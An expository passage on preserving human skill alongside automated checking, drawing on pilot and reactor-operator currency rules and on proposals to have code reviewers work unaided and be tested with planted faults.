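Gan and Gan describe American rules that already require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators to keep in practice. A pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months, and one who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a test every year.

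The reactor rules have the advantage of testing performance as well as counting hours. Advice without measurement seems to achieve less. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often they did.

For code review, an equivalent rule might require each engineer to review some changes every month with the checker switched off. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues also propose moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Doctors at the Japanese clinic effectively worked this way, and their unaided detection didn't decline, although the study wasn't designed to show that the arrangement was the reason. Unaided work is slower, so a company under pressure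 will be tempted to drop it.

The company tests whether the practice is working by planting known faults in changes it has otherwise verified, then counting how many faults the engineers find and how many sound changes they reject. Testing with the checker off measures the engineers' skill, while testing with it on and set to miss the fault shows whether they defer to it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed fault could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining.

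Such tests have to be large. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 sound cases are enough to tell whether a team is far below its target, but not to detect the skill lost in one period, which in their example is less than half the test's margin of error. A company would have to pool results across people or repeat the test over several periods to see a gradual decline.

Planting faults in live work can also backfire. Bainbridge warned against making an automated system fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Separate exercises avoid this, but people may try harder when they know they are being tested.

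Simulation lets people practise on failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Gan and Gan cite a review in which medical trainees who practised deliberately on simulators did better on specific skills than those with traditional clinical training. But Bainbridge observed that unknown faults can't be simulated, and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies over fixed responses.

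Planted errors have the same limit. After a few exercises with double payments, the engineers will check for them by pressing every refund button twice. The next fault may involve two customers and one refund, and the test results won't show whether anyone would find it.
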